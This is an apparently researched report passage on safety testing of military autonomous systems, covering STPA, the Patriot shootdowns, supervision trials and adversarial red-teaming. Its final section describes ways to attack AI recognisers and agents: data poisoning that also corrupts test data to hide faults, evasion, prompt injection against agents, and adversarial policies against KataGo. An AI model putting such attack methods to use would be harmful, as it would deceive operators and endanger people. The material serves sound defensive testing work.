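Ryan Bowers, of the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and John Thomas, of MIT, used STPA before flight tests of the XQ-58A, an uncrewed aircraft. In July 2023 it became the first drone in the heaviest US category to fly under the control of machine-learning agents. The agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They controlled the throttle, the roll rate and how hard the aircraft pulled up or pushed down.

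The aircraft had several safeguards. A limiter kept each command between a minimum and a maximum. An automatic cut-off disabled the network if speed or altitude went out of bounds, and the network's own software contained a second cut-off. The developers had also trained the network to stay within the limits, and a remote pilot could disable it at any time.

The STPA team began after the usual airworthiness and safety reviews and met for 11 days over three sessions, including training. Bowers and Thomas describe treating the network as a black box that could do anything at any moment, and asking whether the safeguards could handle whatever it did. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, the team found 50 additional safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures.

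The abstract of their 2023 paper, reproduced in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, picks out four findings, and the slides explain most of them in more detail:

- The limiter checked each command separately. A hard pull and a fast roll could each be acceptable but unsafe together. The limiter also took no account of earlier commands, so it could not stop the network from making the aircraft swing more and more widely.
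- Testers could not easily change the cut-off's limits to match the speeds and altitudes approved for the test.
- "Autonomy mode" did not always mean that the network was in control, and confusion about who was flying could have been catastrophic.
- A scripted manoeuvre levelled the aircraft before returning control to the pilot, but it introduced new risks. For example, levelling off could be dangerous if the crewed chase aircraft was straight ahead.

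The limiter is a good example of this hazard because it could work without any fault and still let through an unsafe manoeuvre. All four findings concern the equipment and people around the network, so the analysts did not have to understand how the network made its decisions.

By then the aircraft's design was fixed. Bowers and Thomas call some of the remedies band-aids and recommend doing STPA during design. Procedures are also the last resort under MIL-STD-882E, so the 49 procedural changes are a sign that the analysis came late.

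The study shows that the standard reviews left gaps in this programme, but not how many of the 50 issues would have led to an accident, because nobody flew the tests with the old procedures. The total also depends on how finely the analysts divided the issues. There was no comparison team, and another group given 11 more days and a different method would probably have found some of the same problems. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, so independent replication would be useful.

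A broader evaluation found similar benefits but has some of the same weaknesses. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. About 20 FAA specialists, along with experts from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies, applied STPA to real aircraft systems that had already gone through standard safety assessment. They found flaws that the earlier teams had missed. The organisers then compared both sets of findings with problems that had occurred in service, which neither group had known about. This is a better test than asking people whether they like a method, but much of the published evidence consists of the participants' opinions, and Thomas was again an author.

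### Accidents in recent tests

On 20 August 2025 Reuters reported two accidents in US Navy tests of autonomous boats. In July, one boat stalled off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. DroneXL's *US Navy Drone Boat Program Faces Crashes* (2025) identifies the moving boat as BlackSea Technologies' and the stalled one as its rival Saronic's. Weeks earlier, in a separate test, a BlackSea craft suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water.

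These events can be sorted by STPA's types, although the reports do not establish which commands the operators and programs sent:

| Event | Likely unsafe control action | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Saronic boat stalls | Software stops driving the boat while others are moving nearby | Stopped too soon |
| BlackSea boat hits it | Nobody, and no program, stops the moving boat or turns it away | Not given |
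| Towed boat accelerates | Software or an operator applies power while the boat is under tow | Given |

The collision could also belong under "too late". The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of a black boat approaching a drifting grey one at high speed. The video would probably look much the same whether an order to stop came a second too late or not at all.

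*Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (TechCentral.ie, 2025), which draws on the Reuters report, lists the causes as software issues, communication failures and human error, and also mentions poor coordination between onboard systems and external software. These causes belong in step 4 because they could explain why a command was unsafe. For instance, a communication failure might have delayed an order to stop or left a boat following an old order to go.

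The stall may well have been an ordinary software fault, so these accidents may not be pure cases of the kind in which no part is broken. But a stationary boat does little harm by itself. If engineers fixed only the software fault, a boat that ran out of fuel could still be hit. An STPA team would also ask what should alert the other boats to keep clear.

A wrong process model seems to have destroyed an uncrewed fighter, the YFQ-42A, on 6 April 2026. Chomsky reports in *General Atomics YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft returns to flight testing* that it was a total loss shortly after take-off and that nobody was hurt. A safety review blamed the autopilot for miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault YFQ-42 Mishap*. General Atomics' president, David Alexander, said that the company's standard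 autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours, but on aircraft that do not manoeuvre hard. The fighter had a new autopilot meant for sharp turns, so those hours were little help in judging it.

### What STPA leaves out

STPA does not estimate probabilities. An analyst who finds that a drone might fire after a return order can assign the severity that the risk table in MIL-STD-882E requires, but not the probability. The Department of Defense also warns in its guidebook that the quality of the results can vary widely with the analysts' knowledge of the method and the system. Two competent teams could produce different lists of findings, and neither could prove that its list was complete.

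Good analysts are also scarce. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend a team drawn from several disciplines and an expert facilitator, who typically needs years of experience leading large projects. This is a lot to ask of a small weapons programme, although 11 days is little compared with the loss of an aircraft.

Senczyszyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, argues that STPA is not sufficient for reinforcement learning, which, unlike traditional control, is an end-to-end process. In a conventional autopilot, an analyst can find the crosswind estimate and the rule that uses it. A trained network may contain neither in a readable form. The analyst can still list the unsafe commands in step 3, but has much less information for working out in step 4 why the network would give them.

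Senczyszyn extends the analysis to the development of the network, including the rewards it learns from, its safety requirements, its training and its approval. Bowers and Thomas instead assume that any command is possible. Their approach is good for checking safeguards, but it cannot distinguish commands the network gives routinely from those it would never give.

### Turning scenarios into tests

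STPA does not give probabilities, but this matters less if it supplies the scenarios and testing measures them. Suppose that on 1 mission in 5,000, operators order a drone to return while it still has permission to fire. Random test missions would seldom include that situation, but a tester who has read the analysis can create it on the first run. If the return order does not cancel the permission, the drone will probably fire.

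Failure-path testing is the method for this. A failure path is a sequence of events that could lead to an error or an unwanted outcome, and testers deliberately take the system down it. For the drone, the test could go as follows:

1. Testers set up the situation in a simulator, with the vehicle in range and permission to fire in force.
2. They order a return at different moments, and also delay, repeat or drop the radio message.
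3. The drone passes if it fires no missile after the order and the screen shows the weapon's true status.
4. Programmers add the test to an automatic suite that runs after every software change.

Once the designers have corrected the fault, testers can estimate what risk remains:

P(accident) = P(scenario arises) × P(harm, given the scenario)

If about 3,000 independent and representative runs produce no launch, the 3/n rule puts the second factor below 1 in 1,000. Multiplying that by 1 in 5,000 gives a risk from this scenario of less than 1 in 5 million missions. But the 1-in-5,000 figure has to come from exercises or operational records, which a new weapon may not have. The result also covers only this scenario, and any scenarios the analysts missed would add to the total risk.

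Some paths are hard to test because of how the weapon is built. On the XQ-58A, testers could not try the automatic cut-off without flying the aircraft to its real limits, where a faulty cut-off would be most dangerous. Bowers and Thomas recommend making the limits adjustable and involving testers early in the design. With adjustable limits, a team could set an artificial minimum altitude of 5,000 metres and test the cut-off well above the ground.

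The Department of Defense warns that mapping every failure path in a complex system is difficult, and that testers can miss a failure that isn't immediately apparent. For instance, the drone might obey the return order but keep the old permission in memory until its next flight, so testers who stopped at landing would record a pass.

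## Human supervision that fails

Many safeguards depend on an operator to notice that a recogniser has labelled a bus as a missile launcher, or that a drone still has permission to fire, and to stop the attack. These safeguards fail when the operator is formally in charge of the weapon but does not or cannot catch its error.

Human supervision fails for four main reasons. The first is automation bias, or unwarranted reliance on a machine, where the operator could see the error but accepts the machine's answer anyway. Second, an operator who would check the answer may have too little time. Third, an operator may have enough time but understand too little of what the system is doing, perhaps because the screen shows a label without the evidence behind it. The fourth is an ambiguous handover, where people are wrong or unsure about whether they or the machine will take the next step. These causes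 need different remedies. More time helps an operator who is rushed, but an operator who trusts the machine completely will still approve its mistake.

### In, on and out of the loop

In its guidebook, the Department of Defense calls the three degrees of human involvement in, on and out of the loop. For a weapon, they work out roughly like this:

| Human's position | Human's task | If the human does nothing | What a test must show |
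|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approve or reject each attack | The weapon holds fire | People reject wrong attacks and approve right ones in time |
| On the loop | Watch, and step in if something goes wrong | The weapon fires | People notice an error and stop it before the shot |
| Out of the loop | None during the attack | The weapon fires | The weapon is safe enough by itself |

The third column matters most when time is short. Suppose one decision in five takes longer than the time available. With a human in the loop, a fifth of real incoming missiles get through, while with a human on the loop, the weapon fires at a fifth of its false targets. A commander who expects a mass missile attack may reasonably prefer the risk of firing at false targets.

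The Department of Defense wants testers to run a weapon with and without a human involved, and to test the switch between the two. It also wants them to test cases in which everyone expects a person to step in and nobody does. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Department acknowledges that having a person present may not ensure such judgment. In missile defence, the operator may have too little time to respond, may trust the system blindly, or may refuse to trust it.

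### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier can mislead an operator who approves whatever it flags. Suppose a radar follows 1,000 moving objects, known as tracks, and 10 of them are hostile. If the classifier flags 99 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 990, about 20 of the roughly 30 flagged tracks will not be hostile.

- Correct alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
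- False alerts: 990 × 0.02 = 19.8
- Share of alerts that are correct: 9.9 ÷ 29.7 = 1/3

The operator sees about 30 alerts, of which 10 are correct. An operator who approves them all is wrong about two-thirds of the time, even though the classifier has labelled 98 per cent of the tracks correctly.

The result depends heavily on the base rate (the share of tracks that are hostile). If 500 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, the same classifier would produce 495 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so 98 per cent of its alerts would be right. An exercise designed to let crews practise shooting down missiles could easily have a ratio like that. Crews would learn that alerts are almost always right, and would then expect the same in operations where most aircraft are friendly. Some automation bias may therefore be a reasonable response to unrepresentative training.

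A careful operator greatly reduces mistaken attacks but does not eliminate them. If the operator rejects 90 per cent of the false alerts and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the correct ones, about two false alerts and nine correct ones remain, so roughly one attack in six would still follow a false alert.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

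The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot's computer identifies hostile missiles partly by how they fly. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were broad enough to cover the many types in use worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

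The transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and did not have a full picture of the airspace. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on identifying false alarms. The British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

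US investigators found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also found that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules themselves among the contributory factors.

The sources disagree about how long the crew had. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of the human factors in both shootdowns. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) puts the decision time for the Tornado at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time since the symbol appeared and the time left to fire. If the crew had a minute, they could have asked the neighbouring battery what it saw, and automation bias would be an important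 part of the explanation, but even a sceptical crew could have done little in ten seconds.

After the Tornado, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the false target, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

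This ambiguous handover would fit easily into an STPA table, because the director gave a command based on a wrong process model. The standby rule was meant to give people more control over firing, but it also created a new way to fire by accident.

The official summary gives a somewhat different impression, suggesting that the staff intended to fire. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, US Central Command wrote that both batteries had reported an incoming Iraqi missile and that the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile". The summary does not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. Hawley's team read documents from the official inquiries, so the technical explanation is probably sound, but the director's intent is harder to establish afterwards. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight.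 Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What earlier Patriot tests had shown

The Army had plenty of warning about Patriot's faults. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown the system misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and operator training did not cover it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, adds that the encrypted transponder system had performed poorly in many training exercises. According to an Army briefing described by CBS-11, a Texas television station, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and this information had not been shared.

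The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the classification errors, but Hawley found that no test had ever checked this. Testers treated soldiers' performance as a support matter, separate from the system's performance. When people had trouble in a test, programme staff commonly called it a training issue to fix later, and most of these issues were never fixed.

Friendly flights also far outnumbered missile engagements in the war. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. The two mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft amount to one per 20,500 sorties, which would look excellent in a test report, but they made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements in all. By the 3/n rule, testers would need more than 60,000 sorties without a mistaken engagement to demonstrate a rate of one in 20,500.

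The same figures also provide the best argument for automation, because Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or casualties. The Board called the missile defence a substantial success, while also recommending more operator control. But tighter control can weaken the defence. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so the restriction was never tested.

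*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system to show how differently organisations can use similar technology. The Navy had a similar accident in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aircrew ejected safely, as Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, which describes the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship's crew had mistaken a friendly jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. That is at least five times as long as the Tornado decision took, so extra time isn't enough when people do not understand what is happening.

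### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary investigation indicated that the US military had carried out the strike, probably because of an intelligence error on the target list, according to Washington Post reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

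US forces were using the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a program that combines data to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model was embedded in Maven and that about 1,000 targets were suggested on the first day.

Accounts of what went wrong differ:

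- Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. They named flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing factors. The headline goes well beyond this.
- The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the analyst's note was missed and the military's systems did not exchange information.
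- The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people who were working from outdated information.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, from September 2026.

Official findings would help to settle this, but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. More than 120 House Democrats asked on 12 March whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. An investigation began that month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By July lawmakers were demanding the results, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*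 (2026).

Palantir's statement and the reported finding of over-reliance could both be true, because a targeting program can work as designed on an out-of-date entry and its speed can still weaken the human check. Semafor reports that Maven reduces hours or days of work to minutes. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, while 20 teams sharing the list would have 29 minutes. Outsiders cannot tell whether time was short without knowing how many people reviewed the list.

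It is also possible that AI made no difference. Even without AI and with plenty of time, a reviewer with the same old information would have had little reason to doubt the entry. But better information was available from the school's website and social media, and from satellite images that showed new walls and a separate entrance. A human check adds most when the person examines information the machine has not already used. To show that over-reliance contributed, investigators would need to establish that reviewers would normally have compared old and new images, but skipped this because they trusted the program or were hurrying to keep up with it.

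### How trials measure supervision

A Department of Defense manual requires operational testers to assess whether users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected operating envelope, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. The manual also lists response time and workload, but defines them as how quickly the system responds and how much work it can handle, so a programme could measure both without learning anything about the operator. Elsewhere, the manual calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, which would help to fill this gap.

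A trial of an air-defence crew could go as follows:

1. Crews work realistic shifts in a simulator, with roughly as many friendly aircraft per enemy missile as they would see in war.
2. Testers seed errors among the correct alerts. For example, they label a descending friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and switch off its transponder.
3. They record which errors the crew catches, how long this takes, and how many correct alerts the crew rejects.
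4. They pause the simulation, blank the screens and question the crew about the situation.
5. They ask the crew to predict what the system will do next, and then let it run.

Step 3 has to include the correct alerts because a crew that rejects every alert will catch every seeded error but also let every missile through. The average response time is also not enough on its own. If half the decisions take 4 seconds and half take 12, the average is 8 seconds, which is within a ten-second limit even though the crew misses that limit half the time.

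The questions in step 4 measure situation awareness, which has three parts: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. An operator might know that a track is at 18,000 feet and descending but not realise that it is following the normal route to a friendly airfield. Testers can measure workload by asking operators to rate it, recording their heart rate or giving them a small extra task and seeing when they neglect it.

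Step 5 takes little effort and might well have prevented the second Patriot shootdown. A tester could have asked tactical directors what would happen if they ordered launchers to ready while a battery was in automatic mode. Any director who answered "nothing yet" would have exposed the hazard. Operators may find it harder to predict what learned systems will do. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, recommends that developers consider early on how to make a system explainable to its operators, and suggests having operators work with developers from the start.

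Testers can measure how much supervision adds by running the same scenarios with and without the crew. If the system attacks 20 friendly aircraft on its own and 14 with a crew in charge, the crew has prevented 30 per cent of the errors, and a safety case that assumes 90 per cent is badly wrong.

Many programmes have relied on questionnaires instead. Hawley warns that operators who are new to a system often "don't know what they don't know", so they may be satisfied with a display that leaves out something vital. Poor training also spoils the results, because testers cannot tell whether a crew failed because of the design or the training. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook that its models and measures for teams of humans and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature.

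### Do test crews behave like crews at war?

People in a trial know someone is watching them and may well expect faults, whereas a crew at war may have seen nothing unusual for weeks. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

A realistically boring trial takes many hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews catch at least 95 per cent of errors, testers need 59 catches in a row. With one seeded error per eight-hour shift, that takes 472 hours. With ten errors an hour it takes about six hours, but the crew will soon start looking for them and will be more alert than crews on ordinary duty.

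Testers can reduce this problem by hiding occasional errors in routine simulator training over several months, without telling crews which sessions are being assessed. Doing the same on live equipment would be dangerous, since a false track and a launcher at ready were enough to kill Nathan White. Testers would have to disconnect the launchers, and the crew might notice.

The objection weakens a good result much more than a bad one, because crews who miss errors when they are expecting them will probably miss at least as many when they are not. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software and a new command post designed to give crews a better picture of the airspace. The upgrade was meant to correct the problems of 2003, but Hawley reports that friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had been poorly trained for the test, so it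 was not a fair measure of the new equipment, but it did show that that equipment and that training were unsafe together.

Crews in trials and in combat also differ in more than alertness. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed that a missile was coming at them. Hesitating in a simulator endangers no one, so a trial may underestimate how readily frightened people fire. Danger can also make people more careful, as it did when commanders put the launchers on standby after the Tornado was shot down. The F/A-18 was still shot down, because the director had misunderstood or forgotten what the order would do. Testers can look for that kind of misunderstanding in a simulator even if the crew is unusually alert.

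## Hostile manipulation and adaptive red-teaming

The failures described so far were accidents, but an enemy can cause the same failures on purpose by making a missile launcher look like a bus or a friendly truck look like a target. Defence organisations usually treat this as a security problem, but it is also a safety problem, because a deceived weapon may strike its own side or civilians. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, called it an "acute safety challenge" and gave the example of a self-driving car whose software read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, although a person would still have seen a stop sign.

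Failure rates measured on random samples can also mislead when an enemy can influence what the system sees. Suppose a recogniser mistakes a bus for a launcher whenever a certain pattern of shadow falls across the roof, which happens in one image in 10,000. Testers who pick images at random will seldom see the error and will report a low failure rate. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can reproduce it on any bus, and the recogniser will then fail on those buses close to 100 per cent of the time. The 3/n rule limits only how often a failure happens by chance. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, argues that validation in nominal conditions provides no evidence about a model's behaviour once an adversary is present. That is slightly too strong, since a recogniser that fails in nominal conditions is unlikely to do better under attack, but a good score in those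 conditions is not reassuring.

### Kinds of interference

The Department of Defense requires live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems to include poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction attacks. The tests should also include interference with data links, because many weapons depend on messages from an operator.

| Kind | What the enemy does | How it could lead to an unintended engagement |
|---|---|---|
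| Data poisoning | Corrupts the data used to train, validate or test a model | The recogniser learns to label a friendly vehicle as hostile |
| Evasion | Changes what a finished model senses so that it gives a wrong answer | A launcher passes for a bus, and the weapon picks another vehicle nearby |
| Interrogation | Queries the model to learn how it responds | The answers help the enemy to plan an evasion |
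| Extraction | Recovers the model or the data behind it | The enemy practises on a copy |
| Denial or falsification of data links | Blocks messages or sends false ones | An order to call off an attack never arrives |

The table uses "extraction" as security researchers commonly do. The manual's glossary defines it as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which could also describe ordinary data analysis. Its definition of poisoning is more useful because it includes test data. An enemy who corrupts both the training data and the test data could cause a fault in a recogniser and hide it from the testers.

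Interference with data links can make the other kinds of manipulation more dangerous. An operator on the loop can stop a mistaken attack only if the order gets through. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes work on drones that use AI to complete a mission when jamming cuts off human control. This makes jamming less effective, but if the enemy then deceives the drone's recogniser, no operator is in contact with the drone to notice the error.

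Nathaniel Bastian, an Army officer who manages DARPA's SABER programme, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people have focused too much on the model itself. An enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline or the links between them.

### How adaptive red-teaming works

In adaptive red-teaming, people or programs play the enemy and change their approach as they learn how the system and its defences behave. A fixed test set measures performance on images chosen in advance. Adding a fixed list of known attacks makes the test harder, but the attacks still don't change in response to what the system does. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that testers build after the designers have completely specified the defence, using what they know about it and limited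 only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, the testers have to take the change into account and try again.

For a drone that identifies vehicles, the cycle could go as follows:

1. Testers write a threat model, which sets out what the enemy wants and can do. For example, the enemy wants the drone to attack friendly trucks, and can alter the scene but not the drone's software.
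2. The programme decides how much access to give the testers.
3. They make a first attempt, in a simulator or on a range without live weapons.
4. They record what the drone did, including near misses. Perhaps it hesitated over one truck before rejecting it.
5. They revise the attempt to exploit that hesitation, and repeat steps 3 to 5 until they succeed or run out of time.
6. They estimate the consequence for the mission. A wrong label that lasts for one frame may not matter, but one that lasts until the drone fires could kill someone.
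7. Engineers repair the fault.
8. The testers attack the repaired drone, knowing what the engineers changed.

Access in step 2 ranges from white-box, in which testers know the model's design and numerical weights, to black-box, in which they know nothing about its internals. With gray-box access, they can typically run the model on any input but cannot see the weights. White-box testing is a reasonable precaution if the enemy might capture a drone or steal its software, and it saves testers the time of working out the design themselves.

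When testers try several attacks on a model, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring each image by the most successful attack on it, and then averaging over the images. Suppose testers try two attacks on 100 images, and each attack fools the model on 40, with no overlap. Tested with either attack alone, the model appears to withstand 60 per cent of attempts. But an enemy can choose the better attack for each image, so the model is safe on only 20 of them.

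### Defences that passed their own tests

Many attacks on image recognisers use the slope of the model's error to find the small change to an image that increases the error fastest, make that change, and repeat. A defence can make the slope useless even though altered images can still fool the model. A standard attack then fails and the defence appears to work, but testers who know this can happen can switch to a search method that does not need the slope.

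In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all 13 of the defences they examined, which leading machine-learning conferences had recently published. For most of the defences, they reduced the model's accuracy under attack to that of a baseline model. Their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. All but one of the design teams replied, and those that did accepted the results.

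Nearly all the designers had already tested their defences with attacks they called adaptive, which hardly anyone did in 2017. But many had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. It is still strong evidence that designers are poor judges of their own defences. *Position* (2025) describes much the same cycle five years later, in which each defence counters a specific attack and typically offers little resistance to others.

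Adaptive attacks can now be automated against some systems, although Tramèr and colleagues had also concluded that they could not be. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a program that tests AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The program optimises its attacks against each defence. If developers train a detector to catch them, the program can be run again against the new detector. The most robust defences restricted where the inputs to an agent's actions could come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. A comparable rule for a weapon might forbid any attack outside an area set by the commander, whatever the camera seems to show.

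Automated attackers can also help build defences. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacking model and a defending model trained against each other, and the defender's score on separate prompt injection tests rose almost continuously. However, some attackers settled on a narrow class of attacks, and beating such an attacker is little evidence that a defender can resist other kinds.

Language models are quite unlike a missile seeker. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) is closer, because its attacks interfere with the sensor readings and motor commands of a simulated humanoid robot. AI agents wrote attacks and defences and revised them after each round:

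| Condition | Runs | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 8 | 8 |
| Defence only | 8 | 8 |
| Attack only | 40 | 10 |
| Attack and defence | 120 | 25 |

The defences fixed some failures, but the robot did no better overall, reaching the goal in 21 per cent of attacked runs with them and 25 per cent without. In 90 of the 120 defended runs, the robot faced attacks that had stopped it when undefended, and it reached the goal in 11. The other 30 runs seem to have used attacks that the undefended robot had survived, but the defended robot reached the goal in only 14 of them, so the defences apparently made some previously harmless attacks effective. Testers who ran the defended robot only without an attacker would have seen it succeed in all eight runs.

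### Superhuman Go programs with simple weaknesses

The best evidence that more capable systems can also be manipulated comes from research on the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs purely to beat it. These adversaries could make only legal moves, but they had gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position during training.

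The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. After training with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's computing budget, it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead before a move). The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and attacked the repaired version. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7 per cent, when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough for superhuman play. Against the version without the passing rule, it still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

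Both adversaries play Go badly and lose to amateurs. They beat KataGo only by steering it into positions it misjudges. Ordinary opponents rarely create such positions, so more games against professionals would probably have raised confidence in KataGo without revealing the fault.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was to train KataGo on hand-made examples of the ring attack. The original adversary's win rate fell to zero, but rose to 92 per cent after the adversary was trained further, using 8 per cent as much computation as the defence. The second defence was nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat the earlier attackers nearly every time, but a new adversary trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation beat it in 81 per cent of games. The third defence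 was to use a different type of neural network, which was also vulnerable to the ring attack.

The defences made the attacks harder, but strong attackers still won 56 per cent of games against the first defence and 42 per cent against the second when the defenders examined 65,536 positions per move. Those failure rates are far too high for a safety function. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that practises only against itself may never explore some kinds of position.

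How much this matters for weapons depends mainly on the enemy's access to the system being attacked. The adversaries trained on a very large number of games against a copy of their victim, which an enemy facing a new drone would not have. But an enemy who captured one might be able to run its software, and the ring attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without retraining, so training against a similar system might be enough. An attack in the field would also have to work despite changes in light, distance and angle. However, a Go program should be easier to defend than a weapon in some respects, because it receives the exact board position and its opponent has few options.

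### Searching for the likeliest accident

A learning program can also look for failures that can happen without an enemy. In adaptive stress testing, the program controls chance events in a simulator, such as wind or the movements of other aircraft, and learns which sequence leads to a failure. This differs from boundary search, which chooses the settings of a scenario rather than what happens at each moment within it.

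*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains how the program scores each run. At every step it adds log p, where p is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the event it chose. At the end it adds a reward if the run ended in failure, or subtracts the miss distance if it did not. The penalty for missing guides the search towards failures, and the logarithms favour likely ones, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. Three independent events, each with a probability of 0.1, have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, so they would score higher than a single event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Without the log p terms, the program would mostly find freak accidents that no design could prevent, such as another vehicle swerving into the way at the last moment.

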